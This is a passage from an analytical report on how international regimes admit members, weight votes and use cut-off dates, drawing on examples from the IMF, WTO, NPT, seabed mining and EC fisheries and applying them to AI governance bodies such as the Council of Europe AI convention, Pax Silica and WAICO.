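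Leech (2003), in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*, found more examples inside the IMF, where countries form groups and each group casts its votes as a bloc on the executive board. In the group then led by Spain, five Central American countries together held 10% of the votes. Any two of Spain, Mexico and Venezuela had a majority, and none of the three could reach one alone, even with the votes of all five Central American countries. The five therefore had no power, assuming that the group decided by simple majority. In the Nordic and Baltic group, Estonia's 902 votes could never be decisive either, although Iceland's 1,426 could.

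A milder version of the problem is almost unavoidable in small groups. *Inconsistent weighting in weighted voting games* (Béal, Deschamps and colleagues, 2021) shows that if three or four members all have different numbers of votes, at least two of them have equal power under any threshold. One example is a former association of three French municipalities with seven, five and three seats. Decisions needed a simple majority of eight, so any two could outvote the third, and all three were equally powerful. Likewise, if four governments negotiated four different voting weights for a joint AI project, at least two of them would still have equal power.

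These flaws can go unnoticed for a long time. Leech observes that a well-known 1997 book on the Council of Ministers discussed power indices without mentioning that Luxembourg had once had no power. Yet a proposed set of weights is easy to check. Nine members can vote in only 512 ways, and Brams and Affuso described efficient methods for larger bodies. Founders could calculate each member's voting power for each threshold under discussion, then repeat the calculation for each likely group of new members.

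*Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley-Shubik or the Penrose-Banzhaf Power Index* (2024) proves that it is computationally very hard, in general, to tell whether any group chosen from a list of candidates would raise, lower or preserve a given member's power. This difficulty is little protection against manipulation in a small regime, because an incumbent with only a handful of applicants could try every combination.

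### What the indices leave out

Penrose's measure treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, but real governments do not vote that way. Suppose B and C, in the example with five of eight votes needed, are allies that always vote together. They now have a veto as a pair. Although each member's number of votes and the threshold stay the same, A's chance of being decisive drops from 62.5% to 25% and D's doubles to 25%, which makes the newcomer with one vote as powerful as the founder with three.

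Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, object on these grounds and add that the indices cannot measure the power to set the agenda. The European Commission drafts the proposals that governments vote on but has no votes in the Council. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the assumption of random voting on American and European election results and rejected it. Their evidence comes from elections with many voters, so it applies less to a council of ten governments, though nobody claims that governments vote at random either.

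Members also settle much before any vote. According to Koenig and Braeuninger (1998), the Luxembourg Accords of 1966 gave every EEC member a veto in practice until the mid-1980s, even where the treaty allowed majority decisions. Luxembourg could therefore block decisions for much of the time when its formal power was zero, and its gain in formal power in 1973 probably changed very little.

Defenders of the indices accept most of this, but reply that the indices measure the power each member has under the voting rule, not what diplomacy adds or takes away. Felsenthal and Machover compare this to equality before the law, which does not promise that people will do equally well. Leech adds that founders could hardly set votes any other way. If weights reflected alliances, France would deserve fewer votes for often siding with Germany, and there would be no principle for deciding how many votes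 a newcomer should get. The experiment in *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* offers some support. When people traded favours in supervised chat rooms, with other political pressures mostly removed, the two main indices tracked their power, but their shares of the votes did not.

The reply is convincing for designing a voting rule but much less so for predicting its results. It is strongest where a voting power index is zero, because that finding needs no assumption about how members behave. Under the 12-vote rule in 1958, for example, Luxembourg's vote could not have changed a result however the other members voted. Informal consensus can make up for such a flaw, but only as long as the other members choose to keep it. Felsenthal and Machover argue that even long negotiations are a series of straw polls held with the formal rule in mind. A small state that joins an AI regime on the promise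 that decisions are never put to a vote would still benefit from checking how much voting power the formal rule gives it.

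## How applicants are admitted or refused

In most regimes, existing members decide whether to admit an applicant. The table lists entry rules from most open to most closed.

| Entry rule | Example | What the applicant does | Who can keep it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any state may join | Outer Space Treaty | Deposits a document accepting the treaty | Nobody |
| Adherence to principles | OECD AI Principles | Declares support and asks to adhere | OECD members, though they have little reason to |
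| Invitation | Council of Europe convention on AI | Asks for an invitation | Any party |
| Negotiated terms | WTO | Bargains with every member that wants concessions | A third of the members on paper, any member in practice |
| Consensus | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Applies and lobbies every member | Any member |

The names of these rules don't reliably show how strict they are. Under the Council of Europe convention, for example, a single unwilling party can block an invitation, even though an invitation sounds easier to get than consensus.

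The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has open entry. A state joins by depositing a document with the American, British or Russian government, and no one votes on it. The World AI Cooperation Organization also has open membership. Founders who choose this rule give up control over who joins later, so they have more reason to settle thresholds and vetoes beforehand.

### Adherence without a vote

The OECD's AI Principles are almost as easy to join, because adherents take on no binding duties. Six non-members, including Brazil and Colombia, adhered on the day the OECD adopted the principles in May 2019. Colombia took from 2013 to 2020 to become a full OECD member.

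Adherents outside the OECD cannot vote on the Principles, because they are a recommendation of the OECD Council, where only members decide. When the Council revised them in May 2024, Brazil could comment on the changes but not vote on them. A government can also support the ideas without adhering. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's text.

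The Hiroshima Process Friends Group works similarly. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Japan launched the Friends Group in May 2024 for governments that support the process, and 49 countries and regions took part from the start. Members attend meetings and receive information, but the G7 keeps control of the principles and code.

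Easy entry has not led to wide participation. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven international initiatives, including the OECD Principles, and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. Some of the seven, such as the G7's, were closed to most of those countries, so the figure partly reflects exclusion. But Natorski observes that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the main AI frameworks, and many of the others could have adhered to the OECD Principles by asking.

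### Who may join the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention treats states differently depending on whether they helped draft it. Besides the Council's 46 members and the EU, eleven states may sign without anyone's consent because they took part in the drafting. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) lists them as the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Five have signed, and the other six still can, since the convention sets no closing date for signature.

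Every other state, including China, India, Brazil and South Korea, needs an invitation. The convention's text, attached to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), allows invitations only after the treaty has entered into force. These states therefore cannot join yet, even if every signatory wants them to.

According to a procedural note by the Council of Europe (2025), once invitations are possible, an applicant will normally write to the Secretary General. The Council's staff will then consult all 46 member states, including those that have not joined the treaty, and any parties from outside the Council. A group of government representatives who deal with legal matters will examine the request before it goes to the Committee of Ministers.

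The applicant then needs all of the following:

- the consent of every party to the convention
- a two-thirds majority in the Committee of Ministers
- a unanimous vote by the parties that have seats on that committee.

If all 46 governments on the committee vote, a two-thirds majority is 31 votes, so 16 governments could block an applicant even if none of them had joined the treaty. A successful applicant has five years to use its invitation and must help pay for monitoring. It cannot exclude or change parts of the treaty for itself by declaring a reservation, except for a limited one available to federal states.

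The convention's text bars no state by name, and in that sense it is, as Hoxtell describes it, universally open to accession. But each party can veto outsiders, so each new party adds another veto. If each party would independently accept a given applicant with probability 0.98, the applicant's chance of getting every party's consent is 90% with five parties, 67% with 20 and 39% with 46. Governments consult each other and trade favours, so the exact figures mean little. Still, an applicant that expects opposition from even a few governments would do better to apply while the treaty has few parties.

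### Ratifications and the first Conference

The EU's ratification in May 2026 was still the only one listed in the Dutch Treaty Database in late October. Albania was the latest state to sign, in June (Council of Europe, 2026).

The convention still needs four ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 member states, none of which has signed separately. If these states leave ratification to the EU, the three Council ratifications must come from the Council's other 19 members, 15 of which have signed. Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino could supply all three. With one more ratification, such as Japan's, the convention would enter into force, and San Marino would have the same power as the EU or Japan to keep India out.

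Hoxtell expects the convention to get the five ratifications it needs but thinks the United States is highly unlikely to ratify it under the Trump administration. If a few important states ratify, others may hurry to follow, because early parties will design the Conference of the Parties. There is no sign of such a rush yet.

The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, which the Explanatory Report defines as the absence of "sustained objection". A party can therefore block the rules, but only by continuing to object. The treaty does not set a threshold for the Conference's later decisions. The Conference's recommendations on how to interpret the treaty will not be legally binding, although parties are supposed to consider them in good faith.

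The Conference can also limit a member's role after admission. If the Council of Europe expels a state for serious violations of its basic principles, the Conference may restrict that state's part in the Conference's work. It may do the same to a party from outside the Council if the Committee of Ministers, where that party has no seat, has broken off relations with it on similar grounds.

### Pax Silica

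Pax Silica grew much faster, from seven signatories of its declaration in December 2025 to 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). By then 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement on access to AI and digital infrastructure. At least ten of them had not signed the declaration, so governments can take part in some of the initiative's work without joining its core.

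The United States appears to control entry to Pax Silica. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reports that Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD attended the launch only as guests. India joined by signing at a ceremony in New Delhi with American officials, according to Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026). Neither account indicates that the other signatories voted on India's admission, though their governments may well have had a say in private.

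Ten participants have since formed an inner group by signing the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, which sets out a shared understanding of the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) names India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. These three joined Pax Silica after its launch, yet signed at what the State Department called a "Founders Retreat". The department's announcement, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), proposes five working groups on subjects such as supply chains and the security of advanced AI.

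The ten will be able to shape that work before most of the other signatories join, if they join at all. India missed the drafting of the first declaration by about two months but was present for the second. For an applicant to an informal group, the joining date may therefore matter less than whether the leading member invites it to the next negotiation.

### Paying for entry to the World Trade Organization

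Any state can apply to join the WTO, and so can a customs territory that runs its own trade policy, such as Hong Kong or Taiwan. Under Article XII of the WTO's founding agreement, applicants join on "terms to be agreed". The applicant first describes its trade laws to a working party that any member may join. It then negotiates tariffs and market access separately with each interested member, and must normally extend any concession it makes to one member to all the others. Two-thirds of the members must approve the final package, but they nearly always decide by consensus.

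China's negotiations began in 1986, under the WTO's predecessor, and ended with its entry in December 2001. It agreed to the ordinary WTO rules and to further obligations that the founding members did not have. Julia Ya Qin discusses these in *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the World Trade Organization Legal System* (2003). Among them were these:

- For 12 years, other members could restrict a surge of Chinese imports on easier grounds than they needed against anyone else. The United States used this provision against Chinese tyres in 2009.
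- For 15 years, members investigating unfairly cheap exports could disregard Chinese prices and costs in certain conditions.
- China had to abolish export duties on all but 84 listed products, although general WTO rules permit such duties.
- Members reviewed China's compliance every year for eight years, with a final review in the tenth.

China defended its export duties on certain raw materials partly on environmental grounds, but the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2012 that the usual exceptions did not apply to China's promise on export duties. A founding member that had made no such promise could have kept the same duties without needing a defence.

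China accepted these terms because it valued membership more than what it conceded. Once inside, it had one vote like every other member and could withhold consensus from later applicants. So a regime can give newcomers equal votes and still put heavier duties on them. An AI regime could likewise require late joiners to accept data centre inspections that the founders never accepted.

A recent member can also set conditions for the next applicant. Georgia joined the WTO in 2000. After its war with Russia in 2008, it refused to accept Russian membership until the two countries agreed in 2011 on international monitoring of trade through two breakaway Georgian regions. Russia, which had applied in 1993, joined in 2012.

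Instead of blocking an applicant, a WTO member can use Article XIII to let it in but decline to apply WTO rules between the two of them. The member must give notice before the membership approves the terms of entry. The United States used this option with Russia and withdrew its notice in December 2012. The option protects the objecting member's interests without shutting the applicant out of everyone else's market. It would be less useful in an AI safety regime, where members mostly care about what a state does at home and less about how it treats any one partner.

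### India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. They formed the group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and by 2016 it had 48 members. It makes all decisions by consensus, including admissions.

In 2008 the members agreed to exempt India from their ban on nuclear trade with countries that do not accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. In return, India promised to follow the group's export guidelines. When it applied for membership in May 2016, India therefore already had much of the trade it wanted and many of a member's obligations. Membership would also have given it a say in future guidelines and a veto.

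The members did not admit India at their meeting in Seoul that June. China objected that India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most states have joined and recognises only five nuclear-armed states. Several other governments had doubts. American support, which had helped win the exemption in 2008, was not enough, and India was still outside the group in 2025.

Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and has not signed the treaty either, applied a week after India. If India had entered first, it could have blocked Pakistan permanently. Late in 2016 Rafael Grossi, a former chair of the group, circulated possible conditions for both applicants. One was that a new member outside the treaty would not block another applicant outside it. The members did not adopt his proposal, but it addressed a real problem, because each new member helps decide on later applicants.

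### Why members refuse applicants who would benefit them

China may simply have thought Indian membership was bad for China. But economists have shown that incumbents may refuse an applicant even when they would all gain from having it in the group. Kevin Roberts explained why in *Dynamic Voting in Clubs*, first circulated in 1999. In his model, members vote on their club's size, and each new member wants a larger club than those who joined earlier. Suppose the decisive voter in a club of five would most like a club of seven. In a club of seven, the decisive voter would be someone else, who might want eleven. If the original voter prefers five to eleven, the club may stay at five.

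Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, extended this reasoning to many kinds of institution. They assume that members care enough about the future and can foresee each other's choices. An arrangement then lasts unless a group with the power to change it prefers another arrangement that would itself last. Members should therefore ignore attractive arrangements that would soon be replaced. In their model, members often resist an improvement because of the further changes it would lead to.

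Suppose a founder gets a benefit of 5 a year from running an AI safety regime alone. With two partners it would get 7, because the three would share costs and information. But the partners would like to admit a fourth member, and with two votes out of three they could do so after one year. The founder would then get only 3 a year, perhaps because the larger group would impose costly rules on its companies.

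The founder's choice depends on its discount factor δ, which is the value today of one unit of benefit that arrives a year from now. Staying alone is worth 5 + 5δ + 5δ² + …, or 5/(1 − δ). Admitting the partners brings 7 in the first year and 3 in every later year, which is worth 7 + 3δ/(1 − δ). The founder refuses them if

5/(1 − δ) > 7 + 3δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 5 > 7 − 4δ, so the founder refuses whenever δ is above 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying alone is worth 50, compared with 34 for admitting the partners. A government would let them in only if it valued next year's benefits at less than half of this year's.

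The partners lose too. Suppose each gets nothing outside the regime, 2 a year in a group of three, and 3 a year in a group of four. To join, they would promise never to admit a fourth member, but the founder has no reason to believe them, since they would gain by breaking the promise once they had the votes.

If the founder sets a rule, before anyone joins, that later admissions must be unanimous, it can veto the fourth member. Admitting the partners is then worth 7/(1 − δ) to the founder, or 70 when the discount factor δ is 0.9. With this protection, the founder admits them, so the regime grows from one member to three and the partners get 2 a year instead of nothing.

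When the founder cares little about the future, the unanimity rule makes the regime smaller instead. At a discount factor of 0.4, the founder would admit the partners even without protection, and the regime would grow to four members. The unanimity rule stops it at three. So whether a veto over admissions makes a regime larger or smaller depends on how large the regime would have become without the veto.

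Weaker protections can also work. A founder with a discount factor of 0.9 will accept partners if the founders ban further admissions for at least seven years. It will also accept them without a ban if it believes that its partners will bring in the fourth member either after a year or never, and that the chance they will do so is below about 56%. Governments are rarely this precise, but they do form views about whom their partners would like to invite next.

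The unanimity rule must be hard to change. If the two partners could repeal it by majority vote, they would repeal it and admit the fourth member, and a founder that foresaw this would stay alone. An easy right to leave might make the rule unnecessary, because a founder that could go back to getting 5 a year on its own would risk nothing by letting the partners in. Going back may be unrealistic in AI, because a government that has shared model designs or security methods cannot take them back when it leaves.

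Unanimity need not keep the fourth member out for ever, either. The founder would lose 4 a year from its entry. If the newcomer gains 3 a year and the two partners gain 1 each, their combined gain of 5 is enough to compensate the founder. The terms that the WTO demands of applicants are partly compensation of this kind, although incumbents can also use their position to ask for far more than they lose.

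Real regimes fit this account only loosely. NATO requires every member to agree to each admission, yet it grew from 12 members in 1949 to 32 in 2024. A veto is therefore compatible with growth, but nobody can observe how large NATO would have become under majority rule. The veto also let Turkey hold up Sweden's entry until January 2024 while it sought concessions on Kurdish groups and pressed Washington to sell it fighter jets.

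It is also hard to find founders who chose unanimity for the reason given in the models. The Council of Europe's convention lets any party veto countries such as China or India joining. This protects parties against unwelcome newcomers and might reassure a cautious government considering ratification. But the drafters may have included the veto mainly because it was the Council's standard wording. According to the Explanatory Report, most of the convention's final clauses follow a template that the Council adopted in 2017 for its conventions in general.

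## Cut-off dates and rules adopted just before new members enter

A veto over admissions lets incumbents decide who joins. They can also use timing to limit what newcomers can decide once inside. If incumbents adopt a rule before newcomers enter, they don't need the newcomers' votes to pass it, and the newcomers will later need the incumbents' votes to change it. Some founders have instead reserved a privilege for those who qualified before a certain date, or offered a special title to those who signed early. These devices have worked, but not equally well, and some led incumbents to lose a member they wanted.

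### The nuclear cut-off of 1967

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. China was the last of the five to do so, in October 1964.

All other parties join as non-nuclear-weapon states. They promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their civilian nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. But they may keep their arsenals while they negotiate, and the treaty does not oblige them to accept inspections.

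The cut-off for nuclear-weapon status under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had passed eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no state could rush to meet it. A future date would have given every state with a weapons programme a reason to test quickly. India exploded its first device in May 1974, more than seven years after the cut-off, so it does not qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

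A state's status under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty depends on whether it tested a weapon before the cut-off date, not on when it joined. France and China stayed out until 1992 and still entered as nuclear-weapon states. South Africa had secretly built six bombs but had not tested any before the cut-off. It dismantled them and joined in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Ukraine inherited many warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, but in 1994 it also had to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

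The founders also made the cut-off date very hard to change, and the parties have never amended the treaty. An amendment needs approval from a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's 35-seat board at the time. China, for example, could block an amendment even if the rest of the roughly 190 parties supported it.

The non-nuclear states had one real chance to bargain. The NPT initially ran for 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and in return the non-nuclear states got a stronger review process, a set of disarmament goals and a resolution on the Middle East. None of these changed the cut-off date, and the non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

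The cut-off has remained the legal rule for more than half a century. After India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, the UN Security Council stated that neither could have nuclear-weapon status under the treaty. But the rule could not stop states outside the treaty from acquiring nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan never joined, nor did Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

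An AI treaty could use a similar cut-off date, allowing a state to keep training models above a certain size only if it had trained one before that date. This rule would be harder to apply than one based on nuclear explosions, which other governments can usually detect and date, because a state could hide a training run or dispute its size. The privilege might also lose its value quickly if developers learned to reach the same capability with less computing power.

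### Pioneer investors in seabed mining

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea puts minerals on the deep seabed, beyond any country's jurisdiction, under an international authority. When governments adopted the convention in April 1982, several states and companies had already spent heavily looking for nodules rich in nickel, copper and cobalt. A resolution adopted with the convention protected them as "pioneer investors".

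The resolution named France, India, Japan and the Soviet Union, along with four consortia of mostly Western companies. To qualify, each had to spend at least $30 million on seabed mining before 1 January 1983, a tenth of it on surveying a particular area. Developing countries had until 1 January 1985. Unlike the NPT's cut-off, these dates were still in the future when the resolution was adopted, so an investor that had not yet spent enough could still qualify by spending more.

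A registered pioneer got the exclusive right to explore up to 150,000 square kilometres before the convention entered into force. Once it did, the authority would have to approve the pioneer's plan of work if the plan met the rules. Pioneers would also have priority over all other applicants, except the authority's own mining company, when the authority allocated limited rights to produce metals. In return, each had to find an area big enough for two mines and leave half of it for the authority.

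The dates did not hold for long. The commission preparing the new authority relaxed the terms in 1986. India registered first, in August 1987, and France, Japan and the Soviet Union followed that December. China, South Korea and a consortium of mainly Eastern European states registered between 1991 and 1994.

The four Western consortia never registered. The United States had voted against the convention and issued exploration licences under its own law, and other industrial countries also objected to the seabed rules. By the early 1990s the convention was close to entering into force without most of the states that had the money and technology for mining. Governments therefore rewrote the seabed rules in July 1994, four months before the convention entered into force. They dropped the limits on production, so the pioneers' priority for a share of the permitted output became worthless. They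 also promised the Western consortia terms no less favourable than those of the registered pioneers.

The pioneers kept their areas. All seven received 15-year exploration contracts in 2001 and 2002 and later had them extended, although none had begun commercial mining by 2025. An early claim therefore protected the area its holder already had, but it gave little lasting advantage over latecomers that the regime's members wanted to bring in, though the United States has still not joined.

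### The European fishing rules of 1970

Britain, Ireland, Denmark and Norway began talks on joining the European Community on 30 June 1970. On the same day, the six existing members agreed on the principles of a common fisheries policy. They adopted the fisheries regulation on 20 October, while the talks were under way. It required each member to give fishing boats from the others equal access to its waters. The only exception let members reserve a three-mile coastal strip in certain areas for local fishermen, for up to five years.

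The applicants had much richer fishing waters than the Six, so they had the most to lose from equal access. They also had to accept all existing Community law as a condition of entry. If the Six had waited, the applicants would have helped decide the rule as members.

The accession treaty that all four signed in January 1972 shows how much the order mattered. It would have given the ten members 61 votes in the Council of Ministers, with 43 needed to pass a proposal. The Six would have held 42 votes, one short, and the four newcomers 19. Had the newcomers joined before the fishing rule was adopted, they could have blocked it in a weighted vote by voting together. Since each member had a veto in practice at the time, one of them would probably have been enough. Because the rule was already in place, they would instead have needed 43 votes to repeal it, 24 more than they held.

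The Six may have had other motives too. The Community's founding treaty counted fish as an agricultural product, and the Commission had proposed a fisheries policy in 1968, before entry talks were in sight. But the Six disagreed about the policy for two years and then settled it on the day the applicants arrived, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The applicants protested and won temporary exceptions to the equal-access rule. Until the end of 1982, members could reserve the waters within six miles of their coasts for boats that traditionally fished there. The limit was twelve miles in listed areas, which included much of the Scottish, Irish and Norwegian coasts. Norway had wanted a permanent arrangement. Its fisheries minister, Knut Hoem, resigned in January 1972 because he thought the terms did too little for coastal communities.

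Norwegians rejected membership that September by 53.5% to 46.5%. In the three northernmost counties, where many people made their living from fishing, about 70% voted against. But farmers also feared losing their subsidies, and many voters disliked giving up powers that Norway had held only since its independence from Sweden in 1905. The margin was about 143,000 votes out of just over two million, so the fishing rule decided the result if it moved about 72,000 people from yes to no. That is plausible given how strongly the coast voted against membership, but nobody can show that it happened.

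Britain, Ireland and Denmark joined in 1973 and accepted the principle of equal access, which is still in EU law. The rule became far more valuable to the Six in 1977, when members extended their fishing limits to 200 miles. Norway, which had stayed out, also extended its limits that year and could negotiate over access annually. By adopting the rule, the Six secured a right to fish in the new members' waters but may have lost equal access to Norway's, which were among the best any applicant had.

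The newcomers could not repeal the rule, but as members they could keep its supposedly temporary exceptions in place. When the exceptions were about to expire, the members argued for months and in January 1983 agreed on national catch quotas and a renewed coastal belt of up to twelve miles. They have renewed the belt about every ten years since, most recently until the end of 2032.

### Founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization

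A founding-member window attracts early signatories by offering them a title, and sometimes extra rights, that later members may not get. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the main example in AI so far.

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. A Chinese official said then that any willing government could join. However, the details of the organisation's charter were still secret, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. President Putin backed the idea in talks with Xi Jinping in February 2026, and by June China was speeding up the work.

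Kazakhstan's preparations show how short the final stage was. Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* reports that the government opened the agreement to public comment until 15 July and wanted to take part as a founding state. The signing ceremony was the next day. Before the ceremony, Kazinform's *Казахстан планирует подписать соглашение об учреждении Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* described the body as uniting up to 50 participating states. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reports that no country had formally announced membership before the ceremony, so Kazinform's figure may have included governments that were only in talks.

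Twenty-nine states signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The full list in RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) includes China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia. India and the G7 countries did not sign. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, all 29 became founding members by signing.

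Eight more governments signed two weeks later, bringing the total to 37. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Dominica signed on 30 July, and that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July. By November, China's foreign ministry spokesman put the number of founding members at 38, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

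Sources disagree about whether the eight are founding members. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, counts 29 founding members and eight that acceded afterwards. It does not list a 38th member. China calls all 38 members founders. China's usage fits the legal terms better, because the eight signed the same agreement as the others, while a state that accedes normally joins without having signed. SESEC may have used "acceding" to mean joining later.

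Seven governments signed on the last day of July, which suggests a deadline. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also initiated, closed its list of prospective founders on 31 March 2015. If WAICO had a similar deadline, the 38th state either met it unnoticed or was named a founder after it had passed. China may instead have set no deadline and just invited a group of ambassadors to sign together.

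Published accounts describe WAICO's structure only in outline. According to SESEC, a Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can grant observer status to non-members and set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. Any state can reportedly join. Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, but neither Klerk.ru nor SESEC reports the terms that would show what founding status is worth:

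- whether founders have seats, votes or vetoes that later members lack
- how many votes a Council decision needs
- whether existing members must approve a new one
- how many ratifications bring the agreement into force.

The phrase "any state can join" may mean that a state can join simply by accepting the agreement, or only that it can apply for approval.

The founders seem to expect fairly ordinary benefits. Kazakhstan said it aimed to exchange good practice, build its AI capacity and narrow its technological gap with other countries. A state that joined in 2028 would presumably want the same things and might well get them.

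So far the founding window has attracted members quickly, but nothing in these accounts shows that it has limited anyone's influence. China says it welcomes more members. Its own position does not depend on the founding title, because it proposed the organisation, hosts its headquarters and keeps the official record of who has joined. SESEC observes that most members have limited technical capabilities and leaves open whether they will shape WAICO or adopt China-led standards.

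### Who is seated at the first meeting

Signing made these states founders in name, but the agreement binds each one only after it completes its domestic approval. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and China was the first country to do so. Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reports that Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month by prime ministerial decree and told its foreign ministry to notify China.

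Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect. It gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two. The agreement may already be in force, or it may still need more ratifications.

This matters because the first members of a new body normally adopt its rules of procedure. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the WAICO agreement needs ten ratifications and lets the Council adopt its own rules by simple majority. Six governments could then decide how many votes a later change to the rules will need. The table shows the effect of their choice once all 38 signatories had ratified.

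| Threshold for changing the rules | Votes needed out of 38 | Could the 28 later members change the rules without the first ten? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 20 | Yes, with eight votes to spare |
| Two-thirds | 26 | Yes, if at most two of them disagree |
| Three-quarters | 29 | No, they are one vote short |
| Unanimity | 38 | No |

If the first ten chose a three-quarters threshold, they could keep any rule they had adopted for as long as they voted together, even with only 26% of the votes. They could not use the rules of procedure to override the agreement, so they would have much less to decide if the agreement stated how many votes the Council needs.

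Members usually make other decisions at a first meeting that are hard to undo. They choose the head of the secretariat, approve a budget, and decide which working groups to set up and who will chair them. WAICO's stated functions include making technical standards more consistent and AI systems more compatible, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*. A working group on standards could settle many questions before most members had a vote, especially if companies started building to its drafts.

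The order in which states ratify depends heavily on their domestic procedures. Russia's government could accept the agreement by decree, and China's legislature approved it in less than four months. Brazil signed on the same day as Russia and China, but its Congress has to approve treaties. Founding members with slower procedures could therefore, like newcomers, join a Council that others have organised.

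Governments know this, which is partly why the US Senate hurried to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention days before it entered into force in 1997. The first members can also choose to wait, by adopting provisional rules or letting all signatories take part in the preparations, as the drafters of many treaties have done. Their incentive to wait is strongest when the regime cannot work without states that have not yet joined.

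### When timing works

Incumbents who adopt a rule just before others join are taking a gamble. If the newcomer joins anyway, they gain the benefit of the rule. If the rule drives the newcomer away, they lose whatever its membership was worth. Let *g* be the gain from the rule, *V* the value of the newcomer's membership, *p* the chance that the rule drives it away, and *r* the chance that the newcomer gets the rule reversed after joining. Early adoption is worthwhile if

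(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*g* > *pV*

Suppose the rule is worth 2, the newcomer's membership is worth 10, and the newcomer could never reverse the rule. The incumbents should adopt it only if the chance of driving the newcomer away is below about 17%. If the newcomer had an even chance of reversing the rule later, the limit would fall to about 9%. For a minor member worth only 1, with no chance of reversal, the incumbents could accept a risk of up to about 67%.

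The device therefore works best when newcomers need to join more than existing members need them to. British governments wanted access to the Community's market enough to accept a fishing rule they disliked, after France had vetoed their entry in 1963 and 1967. Norwegian voters were more willing to stay out, and Norway signed a free trade agreement with the Community in 1973 that gave its industry much of the access it wanted. In seabed mining, it was mostly the authority that needed the newcomers, because it had little to regulate without the countries that could mine.

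The rule also has to be hard to reopen. Amending the NPT requires the consent of every nuclear-weapon state, and even an attempt might unsettle a treaty that most parties value. Changing the seabed rules was easier in 1994 because the convention was not yet in force. A few months later, governments would have had to use its much more demanding amendment procedure. If a simple majority can change a rule of procedure, the rule gives those who wrote it an advantage only until enough newcomers have joined to change it.

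In AI, both conditions are easiest to meet with states that have no frontier developer and want computing power, models or training from those that do. These states have few alternatives, and no single one can do much damage by refusing. But a regime that limits frontier AI would lose most of its purpose if the United States or China stayed out, so founders who settled the main rules before one of them joined would probably have to reopen them, as governments did with the seabed rules.

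## Voting shares that protect founders from dilution

If founders adopt too many rules before newcomers arrive, they risk losing newcomers whose money or markets they need. They can instead offer newcomers a share of the votes and cap that share in advance. This method requires unequal votes, so it suits joint projects better than treaties that give each state one vote.

Unequal votes are most common in development banks and in bodies that manage trade in a commodity, according to Forethought. Banks usually base votes on what each member has paid in, and commodity bodies base them on exports or imports. Critics of the World Bank complain that old payments still give some large shareholders, especially the United States, more influence than their current costs justify. Votes based on current use adjust more quickly, so a founder loses votes when its share of that use falls.

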